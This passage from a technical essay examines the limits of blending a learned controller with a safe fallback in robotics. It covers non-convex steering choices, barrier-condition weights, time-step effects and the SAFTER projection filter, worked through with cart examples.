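The proof also assumes that the fallback keeps the machine inside a fixed region, but an approaching obstacle shrinks that region. For the cart between two walls, the fallback reduces x² + 2v² at the rate 4v². A cart at rest near the edge of the ellipse has v = 0, so this quantity does not fall at first. If the walls close in, the edge can pass the cart before the fallback has moved it. A guarantee would need a limit on the obstacles' speed and a fallback designed for that limit. Cao and colleagues show only a few example trajectories, which cannot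 replace either.

### When two safe actions average to an unsafe one

Averaging a safe left turn with a safe right turn can steer a robot into a pillar because the safe steering angles do not form a convex set. A set of actions is convex if every weighted average of two actions in the set is also in the set. The accelerations that keep the cart away from one wall form a convex set.

Suppose the robot clears the pillar only if it steers at least 10° to either side. The policy proposes 15° to the right and the fallback proposes 15° to the left. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the blended steering angle moves from right to left, and the robot steers into the pillar for every λ between about 0.17 and 0.83. Switching directly from the policy's action to the fallback's avoids this range because λ is only ever 0 or 1.

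Researchers who combine human and automatic control have known about this for years. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, discusses a weighted average that was already common in assistive wheelchairs. He considers a person and an autopilot who choose different safe routes through a field of obstacles:

- With roughly equal weights, the average route is unsafe.
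- With most of the weight on the autopilot, the machine overrides a choice that was already safe.
- With most of the weight on the person, the autopilot provides little help.

Trautman proves that the average is generally not the best compromise between safety, efficiency and agreement when either side has more than one plausible route. He suggests keeping several candidate routes and choosing among them, but he did no experiments. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that such collisions can happen even among stationary obstacles and can be very hard to predict. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) still describes linear blending as one of the most widely used ways to combine the two commands.

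This objection does not refute the proof for continuous control. If λ reaches 1 while the fallback can still steer left in time, the robot avoids the pillar. But until then it may drive straight at the pillar and swerve only at the last moment, which defeats the purpose of gradual intervention. With a finite time step, it may swerve too late.

The objection also applies more to whole manoeuvres than to instantaneous corrections. At a given moment, a control barrier condition is linear in the action, so if two actions satisfy it, their average does too. The average can be unsafe when an action commits the robot to a direction for long enough to pass the obstacle or hit it. AutoSafe's four main tasks do not test this, because their limits are ranges for position, angle, height or glucose. The quadrotor flights around an obstacle come closer to testing it, but they are only examples.

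There are at least two ways to fix the problem. The 2026 framework for robot arms applies barrier constraints after blending, when it converts the combined command into joint movements. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (2025) divides a non-convex unsafe region into convex parts and uses mixed-integer optimisation, which can make discrete choices such as whether to go left or right. Both require the optimisation that AutoSafe was designed to avoid.

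### Calculating the weight from a barrier condition

A designer can also keep the blend but calculate λ from its effect on safety. In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025), van Wijk, Daş and colleagues simulate the fallback from the current state and write a barrier condition for each point on the simulated path. They then use the smallest λ that satisfies every condition.

This requires no numerical solver. For each condition i, let cᵢ be its value under the proposed action, which is negative if the action breaks the condition. Let gᵢ be how much the value would rise if the fallback took over completely. The value changes in a straight line with λ, so the condition requires cᵢ + λgᵢ ≥ 0. The weight is therefore

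λ = max( 0, largest value of −cᵢ/gᵢ )

over all the conditions with a positive gᵢ. If the barrier conditions are suitably chosen, the fallback's own action always satisfies them, so a solution exists.

The cart 0.51 m from the wall illustrates the calculation with a single condition on the stopping margin d − v²/2. With α = 1, the proposed acceleration gives c = −1.99, and full braking would raise c by g = 2. The weight is therefore 0.995, so the cart brakes at 0.99 m/s² and stays recoverable after the 0.02 s step. AutoSafe's formula with p = 25 gave a weight of 0.61 because it does not account for the effect of the proposed action.

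Van Wijk and colleagues compared the two kinds of blend on a simulated system with the same dynamics and acceleration limits as the cart. The primary controller always accelerated towards the boundary and the fallback always accelerated away from it. The system oscillated at the boundary with the exponential weight but not with the calculated weight. In a second simulation, an aircraft flew along a geofence at 200 m/s. Both blends kept it inside, but the exponential weight swung between 0 and 1 and made the aircraft roll back and forth.

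Blends can oscillate less than barrier filters. In the 2022 drone paper, Singletary and colleagues compared the exponential blend with a barrier program on a simulated pendulum. When they tuned both for a fast approach to the boundary, only the barrier program oscillated. They attribute the oscillation to numerical instability in the optimisation. Tuning and implementation probably matter as much as the choice of method.

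The calculated weight has drawbacks of its own. The simulation has to track how the fallback's path would shift if the state changed. For the aircraft, with eight state variables, this meant integrating 24 equations, compared with 72 for the usual barrier program. The blend also applies one weight to every actuator, so if a drone needs to brake only in the forward direction, it also gets the same share of the fallback's sideways command. Separate weights would solve this, but the simple formula would no longer work.

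Calculating λ from the proposal gives a stronger guarantee, but it has a more serious drawback for reinforcement learning because it loses part of the gradient that made blending attractive. In the cart example, every proposed acceleration above −0.99 m/s² leads to the same executed acceleration of −0.99, so the actor's gradient through the blend is zero. This is another case of action aliasing, and it also occurs with several actuators. When one condition is active, all unsafe proposals on a straight line from the fallback's action lead to the same executed action. Van Wijk and colleagues did not train a policy, so their results don't show how much this would harm learning.

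### Limits that projection shares

Projection has the same difficulty with time steps as blending, although its theorems can make it look safer. If the designer of the cart's barrier function sets α to 100, the condition allows the cart to coast at 0.51 m from the wall. After 0.02 s, the cart has 0.49 m left and needs 0.5 m to stop. A high α therefore has much the same effect as a high sharpness p, since both delay braking until the controller would have to react faster than it can.

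*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that a barrier filter that simulates a fallback can get a solution from it. The safety guarantee then depends on the fallback and the model, as it does for a blend.

In SAFTER, Cinun and Hu prove safety for a simplified robot under continuous control, but the real filter updates its command ten times a second. At the highest permitted speed of 2 m/s, the robot moves 20 cm between updates. A final step clips the command to the permitted range, and the clipped command may no longer satisfy the barrier condition. During each calculation, the filter treats the obstacles in the latest laser scan as fixed. The proof does not cover hidden or moving obstacles, sensor noise, or errors by the separate controller that moves the legs.

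These gaps may partly explain why SAFTER failed much more often on the hardest unfamiliar map than on familiar ones. The failures include falls as well as collisions, so the filter may not have caused all of them. The robot succeeded in 22 of 30 trials on one real course and 23 of 30 on another.

Projection improves on AutoSafe's default design in one way, by evaluating the proposed action as well as the state. A blend could do the same and keep its smooth formula. Before each step, the controller could simulate the blended action for one time step and raise λ only if that action would leave the machine unrecoverable. In the cart example, this check would raise λ from 0.61 to 0.75. The actor would lose some of its gradient in states where the check raised λ, but would keep the blend's ordinary gradient everywhere else.
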